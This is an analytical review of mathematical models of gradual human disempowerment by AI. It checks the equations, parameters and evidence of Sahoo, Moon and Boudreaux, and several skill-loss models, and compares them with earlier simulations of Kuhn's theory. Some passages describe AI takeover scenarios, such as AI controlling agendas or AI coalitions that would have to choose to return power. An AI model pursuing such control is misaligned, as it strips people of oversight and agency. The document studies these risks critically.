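Any threshold between about 0.22 and 0.27 puts all three cases inside Sahoo's ranges if there is no disuse, but no single threshold does if disuse occurs every year. We can't tell from this how Sahoo ran the simulation, since a gradual rise in delegation with occasional disuse might give similar times. But one decay rate is enough to produce the headline results without any salience or feedback, because anything that loses 8% of its value a year will have lost three quarters of it after about 17 years.

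Capacity crosses the threshold in all three cases, which Sahoo treats as evidence that the conclusion is robust. But the equation multiplies capacity by one or less every year, so capacity can never rise. Even if institutions delegated only 1% of their decisions, capacity would still reach 0.25 after about 1,700 years. Changing *δ* and *α* therefore changes only when capacity crosses the threshold. This result follows from how Sahoo wrote the equation, so it isn't evidence about how a society would behave.

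The same problem affects the results on reform. Sahoo reports that standard safeguards, such as registers for contesting AI decisions, delay reaching the threshold from year 18 to year 25. Protected budgets for prevention delay it to year 38, and a full package of reforms lets capacity recover. In the equation, with the threshold at 0.25, capping delegation at 67% delays it to year 25 and capping it at 45% delays it to year 38. No cap can produce a recovery, because nothing in the equation adds capacity, so the reported recovery must come from something outside the published equations.

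Sahoo also calls the system bistable, but capacity holds steady only in years with no delegation and no disuse. If a budget cut lowered capacity in such a year, it would stay at the lower level, so the high state isn't stable.

With delegation at 100%, this is the same equation used earlier for a lock-in by security forces. The absence of rebuilding was an explicit claim in that case, but here it is an unstated assumption about every institution from the first year, including those that have lost hardly any capacity.

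### Adding a way to recover

Sahoo's own text describes recovery. It states that before the threshold, institutions can still mobilise resources to rebuild human expertise. The simplest way to represent this is to add a flow that restores a fraction *g* of the missing capacity each year:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − *δD* − *α* if unused) + *g*(1 − *C* this year)

With full delegation and no disuse, capacity settles at *g*/(*g* + *δ*), where the yearly loss, *δC*, equals the yearly rebuilding, *g*(1 − *C*). If people rebuild a twentieth of the missing capacity each year (*g* = 0.05), Sahoo's baseline settles at 0.38 and never reaches the threshold of 0.25.

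| Case, at full delegation | Long-run capacity with *g* = 0.05 | *g* needed to keep capacity from falling below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.63 | 0.010 |
| Baseline | 0.38 | 0.027 |
| Fast | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| Baseline with disuse every year | 0.23 | 0.057 |

The model's endpoint depends on the rate at which people rebuild missing capacity, *g*, which Sahoo's sensitivity analysis never varied. In the baseline, rebuilding less than 3% of the missing capacity a year is enough to prevent the irreversible loss. With constant disuse, people would need to rebuild about twice as much, and at *g* = 0.05 capacity would still cross the threshold after about 14 years.

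The value 0.05 is only an illustration, and the new term favors recovery because it lets people rebuild at full speed even when hardly any experts are left to teach them. If rebuilding were also proportional to remaining capacity, *g* would have to be about 0.107 in the baseline. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a model of individual skill, makes relearning depend on both the skill a person has left and how much of the work they still do themselves. At full delegation, there would be no relearning, as in Sahoo's equation.

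That would be a reasonable defence of Sahoo's structure, but only for institutions that delegate everything and train nobody. Institutions can also maintain a skill through exercises, as airlines do by having pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Sahoo proposes something similar for governments, with protected budgets for long-term work and some decisions that people must deliberate on themselves. These reforms are sensible if capacity can be rebuilt, and the model would support them better if it included a rebuilding term.

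### The evidence for the numbers

Sahoo supports each rate with several studies. For *δ*, these include research on outsourcing, cited for a loss of 5–15% of operational knowledge per task cycle, and on Pentagon contracting, cited for a 10–12% annual decline in technical capability. For *α*, Sahoo cites work on organisational forgetting, including Cyert and March's 1963 book on the behaviour of firms, cited for an annual loss of 8–12% of institutional memory.

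Some of these sources look unsuitable. Sahoo cites a 1989 book for the yearly loss of skill during the privatisation of Britain's prison service, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. Sahoo also cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as evidence that cognitive skills decay by 10–20% a month.

The units don't match either. Sahoo reports monthly skill losses of 5–20% and says that scaling them to a year gives an *α* of about 0.08 to 0.12, but losses of that size compound to 46–93% a year. A few lines later, Sahoo converts one of the monthly ranges roughly correctly, to 60–95% a year, and calls 0.09 conservative by comparison. Sahoo also takes the decline of 10–15% a month supposedly found in the experiment on people correcting AI decisions and uses it as an annual *δ* of about 0.10 to 0.15. If the monthly figure were right and applied to governments,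 they would lose three quarters of their capacity in about a year.

These are also different kinds of loss. A person who forgets part of a memorised sequence and a ministry that loses some of its economists may both lose 8% of their ability, but the ministry can hire new economists.

### The budget test

Sahoo tests the capacity cascade on US federal spending. According to the paper, spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant 2020 dollars. Its share of total federal spending supposedly fell from about 86% to about 52%. Sahoo concludes that prevention never recovered from the financial crisis.

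The paper's percentages can't be right as shares of federal spending. If the $150 billion for prevention were 86% of federal spending, the whole budget would have been about $174 billion, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so prevention would have been roughly 5%. Perhaps the percentages are shares of prevention and crisis spending combined, in which case crisis spending rose from about $24 billion to $85 billion. Readers can't check this because the paper describes the kinds of spending it counts but doesn't list the budget lines.

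Even with correct figures, this would be a weak test of the model. The government delegated hardly any spending decisions to AI in this period, so *D* was close to zero and only disuse could have reduced capacity. At 9% a year, 17 years of disuse would leave 20% of the original capacity, whereas prevention spending fell by 39%, or 2.8% a year. A budget is also a poor measure of whether officials can challenge an AI's advice, and Congress may have cut spending because its priorities changed.

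Sahoo deserves credit for publishing equations, because they let readers find the missing recovery term with simple arithmetic. The omission would be much harder to notice in a purely verbal argument. Sahoo also acknowledges that the paper uses one country's data, that its rates are uncertain, and that real actors may stir up outrage deliberately.

It also names five indicators that others could use:

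- how much longer people take to decide than AI takes to recommend
- how long policy experts stay in prevention jobs compared with crisis jobs
- whether institutions can coordinate without AI
- how often people challenge AI recommendations
- whether policy drifts towards goals that no group of voters endorsed

Job tenure looks the easiest to measure, since governments keep personnel records. Challenges to AI recommendations are harder to interpret. Sahoo reads a fall in their number as a sign of lost capacity, but people would also object less if the recommendations improved. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting known errors in the recommendations and counting how many of them officials catch.

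### Chains and loops

By comparison, Chin's 2025 pathway chart of gradual loss of control, described earlier, is a one-way path from capable AI to unmet basic needs. Chin classifies this risk as non-linear, which he associates with feedback loops and cascading effects, but the chain he describes contains no loop. He wants to show where people could intervene, and he does no quantitative modelling. Since almost everyone wants capable AI, he places most interventions later in the chain, such as making sure people's needs are met. Such a chart can't show whether the harm would feed on itself or last. In Chin's historical precedent, the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, any self-reinforcing harm was brief, and prices fell and rebounded within half an hour.

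Sienicki and Sienicki also describe disempowerment as a chain, in which people hand over authority, lose meaningful agency, lose any realistic way to restore it, and so become permanently disempowered. The chain has no feedback, but they insist that each step needs its own argument, including the loss of any way to recover, which Sahoo's equation assumes from the start.

Sahoo's model also lacks any organised response to the loss. *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, by a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, describes a model of AI governance that includes one. In the team's diagram, more capable AI causes more harm, harm causes public anger, and anger leads to regulation that slows AI. Activists speed up this balancing loop, and industry lobbying obstructs it. In a smaller companion model, growth levels off if the gap between AI capability and the limits on it leads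 to tighter limits faster than capability accelerates. If the limits tighten more slowly than that, growth is exponential. The model isn't about gradual disempowerment, and the team hasn't yet tested how sensitive it is to its inputs. But it can end in more than one way, so running it could in principle show which assumptions affect the outcome.

### Counting who can decide

In April 2026, the American research institute RAND published a second formal model aimed directly at the loss of human agency. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way if they all agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how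 decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If all five members are people, all ten are entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one coalition is entirely human. If they take a third, people can no longer decide anything without an AI's vote, while the three AIs can decide everything among themselves. Losing the third seat matters more than losing the first two because it removes people's ability to decide alone.

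Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. They describe two other ways people can lose agency: being removed from decisions, and letting AI control the agenda. If an AI cuts 20 proposals to two before the committee meets, all five people still vote, so a count of the votes would show no change.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also satisfy that condition, so whether the end state is disempowerment by AI or a concentration of human power depends on who is in the coalition. Reaching the end state also doesn't explain why society would stay there. Boudreaux gives three reasons in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive.

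The first reason follows from who holds the votes, as long as nobody can change the rules from outside. The other two are claims about how fast people could rebuild, so they need evidence about skills and costs, which we can't get by counting coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. For example, an agency could switch off an AI system for a week and record how quickly its staff took over and how many mistakes they made. Repeating the test every year would show whether the ability to recover was shrinking, and might give a first rough estimate of the rebuilding rate that Sahoo's equation sets to zero.

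## What do models of skill loss add?

People can take a decision back from an AI only if they still know how to make it. Several models published in 2026 cover this part of the disempowerment argument, in which people rely on AI, lose skill for lack of practice, and then rely on AI more. This is a reinforcing loop like the one in Sahoo's equations, with personal skill in place of institutional capacity. Skill is also much easier to measure than influence, because people can take a test without AI help.

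### Delegation and forgetting

*The enrichment paradox* has two stocks, both running from 0 to 1. *H* is human capability and *D* is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI.

change in *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

change in *D* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*]

The first term of the capability equation represents recovery. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn slowly when they know very little. The small constant *ε* lets someone with no skill start learning again. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. People delegate more when AI capability, *K*, exceeds their own, and when others around them delegate.

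In simulations of 100 people, average skill stays above 0.80 as long as *K* is below 0.80. It ends at 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. The paper therefore puts a critical threshold at about 0.85. It measures *K* by AI benchmark scores relative to human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later.

The threshold depends heavily on where the simulated people start, which is at a skill of about 0.80 with 10% of tasks delegated. Suppose *K* is 0.90. With *γ* and *δ* both at 0.5, the square bracket is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, so delegation grows. For people who start at a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2%, it is 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.015, so delegation shrinks and they keep their skill. Without random variation, the skilled state is stable at every *K* below 1. (The simulations also include a "scope", the share of tasks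 AI can do, which is missing from the printed equations.)

The fully dependent state is also stable for all positive parameter values. The paper calls it practically irreversible and claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but its equations don't support this. At the baseline rates (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03), full delegation takes about 146 time steps to reduce skill from 0.80 to 0.01. If AI is then removed, skill returns to 0.50 in about 78 steps, which matches a figure in the paper's sensitivity analysis. A supplement lists recovery from zero as taking about 2,000 steps, but solving the equation gives 92, because relearning speeds up as skill returns.

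People stay dependent because of the delegation equation. Once everyone delegates, social pressure is enough to keep them delegating, even if *K* falls to zero and the AI can't do anything. So the loss of skill can be reversed if people stop using AI, but not if the AI only gets worse.

The model also suggests that making people do some tasks without AI would reduce skill loss. At a *K* of 0.90, requiring this for 20% of tasks raises long-run skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Unreliable AI has a similar effect, with skill ending at 0.35 instead of 0.13 if the AI fails a quarter of the time.

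### A threshold with a formula

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which two stable states exist. In the model, each person works either unaided or with AI. Unaided work is worth *b*ₕ*s*, where *s* is the worker's skill. Work with AI is worth *b*ₐ − *cx*, where *x* is the share of people using AI. The *cx* term represents crowding. AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so it is worth less when there is a lot of it.

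People copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch at random, at a rate *m*. The skill of someone who works unaided rises towards 1, and the skill of someone who uses AI falls towards a floor, *η*. In the simplest version, which tracks only average skill, the equations are:

change in *s* = *r*[1 − (1 − *η*)*x* − *s*]

change in *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*b*ₐ − *cx* − *b*ₕ*s*] + *m*(1 − 2*x*)

Recovery is always possible here, because anyone who goes back to unaided work closes a fixed fraction *r* of their skill gap per unit of time. The system can still be bistable, but only if:

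*b*ₕ(1 − *η*) − *c* > 8*m*

The first term is how much pay unaided work loses when everyone's skill falls to its minimum, and *c* is how much AI-assisted work loses when everyone uses AI. The model can have two stable states only if the first loss exceeds the second by more than 8*m*, because random switching keeps mixing the two groups.

Take the paper's example, with *b*ₕ at 1, *c* at 0.25 and *m* at 0.002. The condition then depends on how much skill AI users retain:

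| Skill retained, *η* | *b*ₕ(1 − *η*) − *c* | Two stable states if AI's benefit *b*ₐ is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.325 and 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.793 and 0.957 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.967 and 0.983 |
| 0.734 or more | 0.016 or less | Never |

In the first row, with AI's benefit at 0.6, either about 0.5% of people use AI or more than 99% do. If the benefit rises above 0.925, nearly everyone switches to AI. They switch back only if the benefit falls below 0.325, so returning it to 0.6 isn't enough. This hysteresis would disappear if people retained about three quarters of their skill while using AI, perhaps because the AI gave hints and left the work to them.

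Relearning is easy in this model, so the trap must come from how workers copy each other. If half of the unaided workers switch to AI, half as many are left to copy, and the fall in average skill also makes copying them less rewarding. The flow of workers back to unaided work therefore weakens more than proportionally, as rebuilding did in Model B.

The simplest version exaggerates the trap because it bases the payoff from working unaided on the whole population's average skill, but someone who keeps practising stays good at the job however many others stop. When Frigerio and his co-authors give each person their own skill, the first term of the condition becomes *b*ₕ(1 − *η*)/(1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* is the rate at which skills change divided by the rate at which people switch. With *η* at zero, the bistable range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96 at *ρ* = 1, and vanishes when *ρ* exceeds 2.76.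 If an unpractised skill halves in three months and people keep to one way of working for about a year, *ρ* is about 2.77, just high enough to remove the trap.

But a high *ρ* also splits the population into experts and people with almost no skill. Counterintuitively, more varied AI output makes widespread use harder to reverse in the model, because it reduces crowding. At *ρ* = 1, people return to unaided work when the benefit falls to 0.79 if *c* is 0.25, but only when it falls to 0.65 if *c* is 0.10.

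### A loop with a missing link

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the data on which companies train AI. Their variables are human cognition *H*, data quality *Q* and model capability *M*:

change in *H* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*_H

change in *Q* = *cH* − *dA* + *r*_Q

change in *M* = *eQ* − *fS* + *r*_M

Here *u* is reliance on AI. *A* is contamination by AI-generated content and is proportional to *u* times *M*. *S* is the resulting noise in the training data. Each *r* is an outside input, such as education, data curation or technical innovation. The recovery term for human cognition, *a*(1 − *u*) + *r*_H, doesn't shrink as cognition declines.

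The paper describes three regimes: everything improves, everything holds steady with outside help, or cognition and data quality fall while AI settles into a narrow range of output. It claims the good state becomes unstable once reliance passes a critical level.

The printed equations have no such critical level. The modeller sets reliance as a constant, and neither data quality nor model capability appears in the equation for human cognition, so the feedback loop is not closed. For any *u* above zero, the system has exactly one equilibrium, which is stable. With *a* and *b* at 1 and no outside help, cognition settles at 4 when *u* is 0.2, at 1 when *u* is 0.5 and at 0.25 when *u* is 0.8. Cognition declines smoothly as reliance rises, and it recovers if reliance falls. The paper places its threshold where the slope of the data quality curve changes fastest, but the system doesn't lose stability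 there.

The equations also undermine one of the paper's recommendations, which is to improve the models by raising *r*_M. Better models produce more AI content, which degrades the data until *M* returns to its earlier level, with *Q* lower than before. Representing the loop in the paper's title would require an equation for *u*, in which people rely on AI more as their cognition falls or the models improve.

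### A stable state that disappears

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, start from research on ageing. They distinguish fluid intelligence *X*, which is reasoning in unfamiliar situations, from crystallised intelligence *Y*, which is accumulated knowledge. Both use a scale like that of IQ, with a mean of 100. Rounded, the equations without AI are:

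change in *X* = 8.37 − 0.244*X* + 0.125*Y*

change in *Y* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161*X*

Both scores can recover because the constants and minus terms pull them back towards their equilibrium, at 88 and 105. AI can change any of the four coefficients, by an amount that grows with machine capability relative to human ability.

The modeller chooses the direction of each change, so the same equations can produce decline or improvement. In one case, AI weakens reasoning directly but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, and the scores for reasoning and knowledge fall by 5.8 and 4.1 points. With more of that help, they rise by 2.3 and 12.2 points.

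In one of the paper's cases, AI only weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, and the stable state vanishes when "machine capacity" reaches 11.98. That number covers only the part of machine capability that doesn't depend on human ability. At normal human scores, the part that does depend on it adds about 52 points, on a scale where a well-educated adult scores 100.

Solving the equations for this case shows that people lose most of their knowledge before the tipping point. The average knowledge score is about 83 when machine capacity is zero, 60 when it is 9, and 33 at the tipping point, where the stable state disappears. On an IQ scale, 33 is more than four standard deviations below the mean.

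The case also depends on the strong assumption that AI at full strength would make better reasoning reduce people's knowledge. Its maximum effect is set at −1.5 times the original link from reasoning to knowledge. If AI changes only this link, Jolakoski and colleagues find no tipping point until the setting reaches −1.234, so AI that only stopped reasoning from contributing to knowledge wouldn't produce one.

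### The four models compared

| Model | Is recovery possible? | Where does bistability come from? | What decides the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The enrichment paradox* | Yes, if people stop using AI | Built in: for any *K* below 1, both end states are stable | AI capability compared with starting skill |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Yes, for anyone who works unaided again | Derived: it requires *b*ₕ(1 − *η*) − *c* > 8*m* | Skill retained under AI use, compared with crowding |
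| Wu and colleagues | Yes, if reliance falls | The paper claims a critical threshold, but the equations have a single stable state | Reliance, which the modeller sets |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Yes, if machine capacity falls far enough before knowledge reaches zero | There is no second stable state; under some settings, the only one disappears | How far AI weakens or reverses the link from reasoning to knowledge |

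None of these models makes lost skill impossible to recover. When a loss persists, it is because people keep using AI, so the most important evidence would be about how people choose between using AI and doing the work themselves.

### What do falling test scores show?

Only *The enrichment paradox* fits an equation to data over time. It uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Students took the 2022 test before generative AI was in common use, so the paper uses internet adoption as its measure of delegation.

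The seven OECD averages weren't enough to estimate the learning rate *α*. Using 102 scores from 15 countries, the paper estimates *α* at 0.013 and *β* at 0.004, and the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores. It also does better than two simpler models on the BIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. A lower BIC is better, and the equation's is 521, compared with 541 for straight lines and 547 for exponential curves.

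The paper counts three parameters for its equation and 16 and 30 for the two alternative models. But the equation also needs a starting score for each country, and Indonesia and Finland can't have had the same one. Counting 15 starting scores as parameters would raise the equation's BIC to about 590, the worst of the three.

Taken literally, the estimates also imply the absurd result that mathematical skill would eventually fall almost to zero if internet adoption stayed at 90%. Learning can keep up with forgetting only while delegation is below *α*/(*α* + *β*), or about 76%. Students with internet access don't hand over 90% of their mathematics to it, so internet adoption can't be a measure of delegation.

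Many other things changed over the same period. 17 of the 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. The paper says the decline began earlier and was steeper in countries with more internet use. But those countries, such as Finland and Sweden, differed in many other ways from countries with less, such as Indonesia and Turkey. The paper also acknowledges that curriculum reform and demographic change are possible causes and that its data can't establish causation.

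Even a perfect fit would not test the loop, because the fitted equation takes delegation as given. With delegation held fixed, the equation is nearly the same as Model A, which has no tipping point. Testing the loop requires data on whether people who lose skill then use AI more. Frigerio and colleagues propose following the same people over time and recording their AI use and their skill without AI.

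### Experiments on AI and skill

Experiments give better evidence for the link from AI use to skill. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not direct answers, or without AI. Jolakoski and colleagues report that unrestricted GPT-4 improved practice scores by about 48%, but that these students then scored 17% lower than the group without AI on a closed-book exam. The tutor improved practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

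This supports the idea that the effect depends on how people use AI. But the exam compared students who had practised in different ways, so the 17% may be skill they never gained. *The enrichment paradox* treats it as forgetting and calculates a *β* of 0.047 per session. A model using that value would show AI destroying existing skills, when it may only slow the learning of new ones.

A study of 19 experienced endoscopists comes closer to measuring the loss of an existing skill. After 12 weeks of colonoscopies with AI, their rate of finding adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI was 21% lower than before in relative terms. A change in patients or workload between the two measurements may account for part of the drop. A modeller most needs to know how quickly the doctors improve again without AI, which a single measurement after 12 weeks can't show. Jolakoski and his co-authors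 know of no multi-year record of human cognition under sustained AI use.

*The enrichment paradox* also cites a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tasks after long reliance on autopilots, and treats this as a 38% fall in average skill. But a failure rate doesn't measure how far average skill has fallen. If the pass mark is 70 and everyone's score drops from 71 to 69, the failure rate goes from zero to 100%, although skill has fallen by only 3%.

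There is less evidence for the return link, from lower skill to more reliance. The paper notes that less experienced programmers accept more suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. This fits the loop, but the comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that programmers accept more suggestions as their own skills decline.

### From skill to influence

None of the four models has a variable for influence, and skill is a poor substitute for it:

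| | Keeps influence | Loses influence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the skill | An electrician whose work AI can't do | A translator whose clients can get the same quality from AI for much less |
| Loses the skill | A driver who can't navigate without GPS but still votes | An official who can no longer tell when an AI's advice is wrong |

The translator can lose her bargaining power without getting any worse at translating. Similarly, in the model by Frigerio and his colleagues, people switch to AI because it has become good enough, and they lose their skill only afterwards. In the first row of their example, the state with little AI use disappears when AI's benefit passes 0.925. Average skill is still about 95% of its maximum at that point, so a survey of skills would not show that the switch was coming.

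The driver's case shows why measured skill loss can be a false alarm. Her vote doesn't depend on her sense of direction, and the time she saves might make her better at something else. *The enrichment paradox* tests this second possibility by letting people put the time they save on one skill into another. In its model, total skill rises slightly, but only while AI is much better at the first skill than the second, and people lose both skills once AI is good at both.

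The official's case is the one Sahoo's capacity equation describes, and it is where skill affects influence most directly. To connect the models, a modeler would have to identify the skills people need to judge an AI's advice, such as auditing accounts or drafting laws. The modeler would also have to estimate how much influence people lose when those skills decline, which PISA scores and adenoma detection rates don't measure.

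Who keeps the skill also matters. Frigerio and colleagues show that average skill can be 0.60 both in a population where most people are moderately skilled and in one where many are experts and many others have almost no skill. The second population may be better at catching an AI's mistakes, because some of its members can still do the work unaided. But everyone else depends on those experts as well as on the AI, so the average could hide a large loss of influence for many people.

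A complete loop would also need a link from influence back to skill. A rule that people must do some work without AI could provide one. The rule helps considerably in *The enrichment paradox*, but the model takes it as given, and in practice somebody has to pass and enforce it. If people lost influence over the state, they could lose the rule too, and their skills would then decline faster.

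## What happened when other verbal theories were turned into models?

Researchers in other fields were turning prose theories into simulations decades before anyone tried it with gradual disempowerment. Two precedents are especially useful. A simulation of a theory of scientific revolutions behaved as the theory predicted, but a critic objected that the modeller had left out an essential part of the theory. When a theory of how companies change was simulated, the companies failed when the theory predicted they would recover.

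### Kuhn's revolutions as equations

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that science changes by replacing old theories as well as by accumulating knowledge. Scientists in a field usually share a paradigm, a body of theory and methods such as Newtonian physics, and spend their time solving the puzzles it raises, which Kuhn called normal science. Some puzzles go unsolved for so long that scientists come to see them as anomalies. When enough anomalies accumulate, the field enters a crisis, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one.

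Kuhn gave no way to check whether the causes he described would produce this life cycle. To find out, Sterman (1982), in *The Growth of Knowledge*, built a system dynamics model of a single paradigm, which he published in a journal in 1985. Its main stocks are solved puzzles, puzzles under attack, anomalies, practitioners, and confidence in the paradigm, which runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Four loops do most of the work:

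- Confidence → (+) share of scientists doing normal research → (+) progress → (+) confidence. This loop is reinforcing.
- Confidence → (+) patience with unsolved puzzles → (−) anomalies → (−) confidence. This loop is reinforcing too.
- Practitioners → (+) students and publications → (+) recruits → (+) practitioners. This is a bandwagon, also reinforcing.
- Solved puzzles → (+) difficulty of the remaining puzzles → (+) anomalies → (−) confidence → (+) solved puzzles. This loop is balancing, and it eventually brings the paradigm down.

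The average puzzle takes two person-years to solve at first, and its difficulty rises in proportion to 1 + (solved puzzles / 400). Scientists wait longer to treat an unsolved puzzle as an anomaly when they are more confident. They wait about four person-years at a confidence of 0.5 and 40 at a confidence of 1. The average puzzle takes four person-years once 400 puzzles have been solved, and 40 person-years only after 7,600.

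In the main run, confidence climbs for three decades, and nearly the whole field then joins within another four. Anomalies start to rise sharply around year 110. Confidence falls, but membership holds up for about 50 years longer, and the paradigm is effectively dead after 280 years. Sterman then changed one assumption at a time:

| Run | Length of life cycle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 280 years | 5,270 |
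| Paradigm twice as powerful | 445 years | 10,350 |
| Scientists tolerate four times as many anomalies | 345 years | 6,210 |
| Patience doesn't depend on confidence | About 130 years | About 1,630 |
| Puzzles never get harder | No crisis | Keeps growing |

The last two runs are the most informative because each switches off a loop. Without the link from confidence to patience, revolutions still happen, so scientists' stubbornness doesn't cause them. But the paradigm produces a third fewer solved puzzles per year, which supports Kuhn's remark that resistance to change has a use. If puzzles never get harder, normal science goes on forever, so the whole life cycle depends on the assumption that difficulty rises.

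Sterman concluded that the exact numbers hardly matter, since changing most of them by a factor of two or more altered the timing but not the pattern. This is true of the numbers in his published table of tests, but the table leaves out the exponent in the difficulty equation, which he sets at 1. If it were 0.5, difficulty would reach ten times its starting level after 39,600 solved puzzles instead of 3,600. Even with all 500 of the model's scientists solving puzzles, that would take more than a thousand years instead of about 80. The paradigm might still fall eventually, but few historians would recognise such a slow process as the one Kuhn described.

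### Is it still Kuhn's theory?

In *On the Very Idea of a System Dynamics Model of Kuhnian Science* (a 1990 conference paper, published in a journal in 1992), the political scientist Jason Wittenberg objected that Sterman had left out too much. Kuhn held that scientists reject a paradigm only in favour of another, after comparing the two, and never just because it is doing badly. In Sterman's model, the rival paradigm is a constant, with confidence fixed at 0.5 for 300 years. Wittenberg found that he could delete this constant, rescale two curves, and get exactly the same results.

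Rescaling the curves keeps the rival's assumed appeal but hides it inside them. If that appeal is constant, though, it can't grow when the old paradigm runs into trouble, and Kuhn thought new theories arose mainly during a crisis. Douglas makes the same complaint about models that hold property rights fixed.

Wittenberg also objected to the reasons scientists have for switching paradigms in Sterman's model. Copernicus's astronomy didn't become more accurate than Ptolemy's until more than half a century after Copernicus died, so its first supporters must have had other reasons, such as its mathematical elegance. Sterman's model starts with five people who already work within the new paradigm, though they still doubt it, so it can't explain why the first people joined.

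Sterman's model nevertheless reproduced the pattern Kuhn described. Wittenberg thought that either Kuhn's theory can explain revolutions without competing paradigms, or the model gets the right pattern from the wrong causes. A model in which human influence collapsed without any coupling between the economy, culture and the state would be ambiguous in the same way. It might show that the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on mutual reinforcement, or it might be a model of a different argument.

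Wittenberg goes too far in arguing that Kuhn's view, taken literally, rules out a valid system dynamics model. Kuhn denied that any algorithm could dictate which theory a scientist should choose, and Wittenberg reasoned that a simulation is an algorithm. But Sterman's equations estimate how many scientists switch theories each year without dictating who should, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

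Sterman, Radzicki and Barlas published comments on the objection in 1992, and Sterman also addressed its main point by building a new model with Wittenberg. Sterman and Wittenberg's *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (1993) describes a model in which each paradigm has its own puzzles, anomalies and members, and new paradigms appear at random at a rate that depends on conditions in the model. Confidence in a paradigm rises when it has fewer anomalies or more solved puzzles than its rivals.

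Adding competition between paradigms changed the model's results about luck. Sterman had suggested from the first model that historical circumstances, personalities and luck might matter less to the broad evolution of science than people think. In the joint model, the circumstances in which a paradigm is born largely determine whether it becomes dominant, and its explanatory power is only weakly related to its success. Explanatory power matters more later, when it affects how long the successful paradigms last. The two results answer somewhat different questions, since paradigms can follow a reliable life cycle even if chance decides which theories go through it. But a model that treated rivals as a constant could not have produced the second result.

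Sterman and Wittenberg didn't claim to have captured Kuhn's theory in full. They acknowledged that filling in the causal links required conjectures that Kuhn might reject.

### When the theory didn't work

Wittenberg had a more general worry about models of theories. Sterman took both his assumptions and the behaviour the model was supposed to reproduce from Kuhn's text, so a match between the two can look almost tautological. Barlas (1992), in *Comments on “On the very idea of a system dynamics model of Kuhnian science”*, replied that the only way to test whether a theory is consistent is to compare the behaviour it claims with the behaviour that follows from its assumptions.

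Barlas has the stronger argument, because the comparison can fail. A good example is the theory of punctuated organisational change, which says that organisations stay stable for long periods, then change almost everything in short bursts. Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, found support for this pattern among American minicomputer makers. Most of these companies' transformations were rapid and affected most or all of their activities.

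Sastry (1997), in *Problems and Paradoxes in a Model of Punctuated Organizational Change*, turned the conventional theory of punctuated change into a simulation. Under a wide range of conditions, the simulated organisations made their big change and then failed. She got the successful transformations that the theory describes only after adding a routine for monitoring how well an organisation fits its environment and a trial period after each big change, during which the organisation suspends further change and stops judging its own performance.

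An example much simpler than her model shows why a trial period can matter. A company reorganises whenever its performance is below 70 at the annual review. Each reorganisation immediately lowers performance by 20 points, and performance then improves by 10 points a year. The company starts at 65, so it reorganises and drops to 45. A year later it is at 55, which is still below 70, so it reorganises again and drops to 35. It is out of business by the sixth review. If it had waited three years before judging the first reorganisation, it would have reached 75 and had no reason to reorganise again.

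I think Sastry's change to the theory was useful because it replaced a hidden assumption with a claim that researchers can check, though someone could say she patched the theory until it gave the right answer. If the trial period matters as much as she found, the companies that survive a big change in turbulent markets should be the ones that gave it time to work. Similarly, adding a recovery term to a model of disempowerment forces both sides to discuss how fast people regain influence.

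According to *The Role of Proactive Strategic Planning in Punctuated Organizational Change*, her simulated organisations change only after performing badly for a long time, so they can't prepare for something they see coming. Jedlička makes a similar point about AI. He expects people to react to the AI they anticipate, so a model in which resistance starts only after people have lost influence leaves out his main mechanism.

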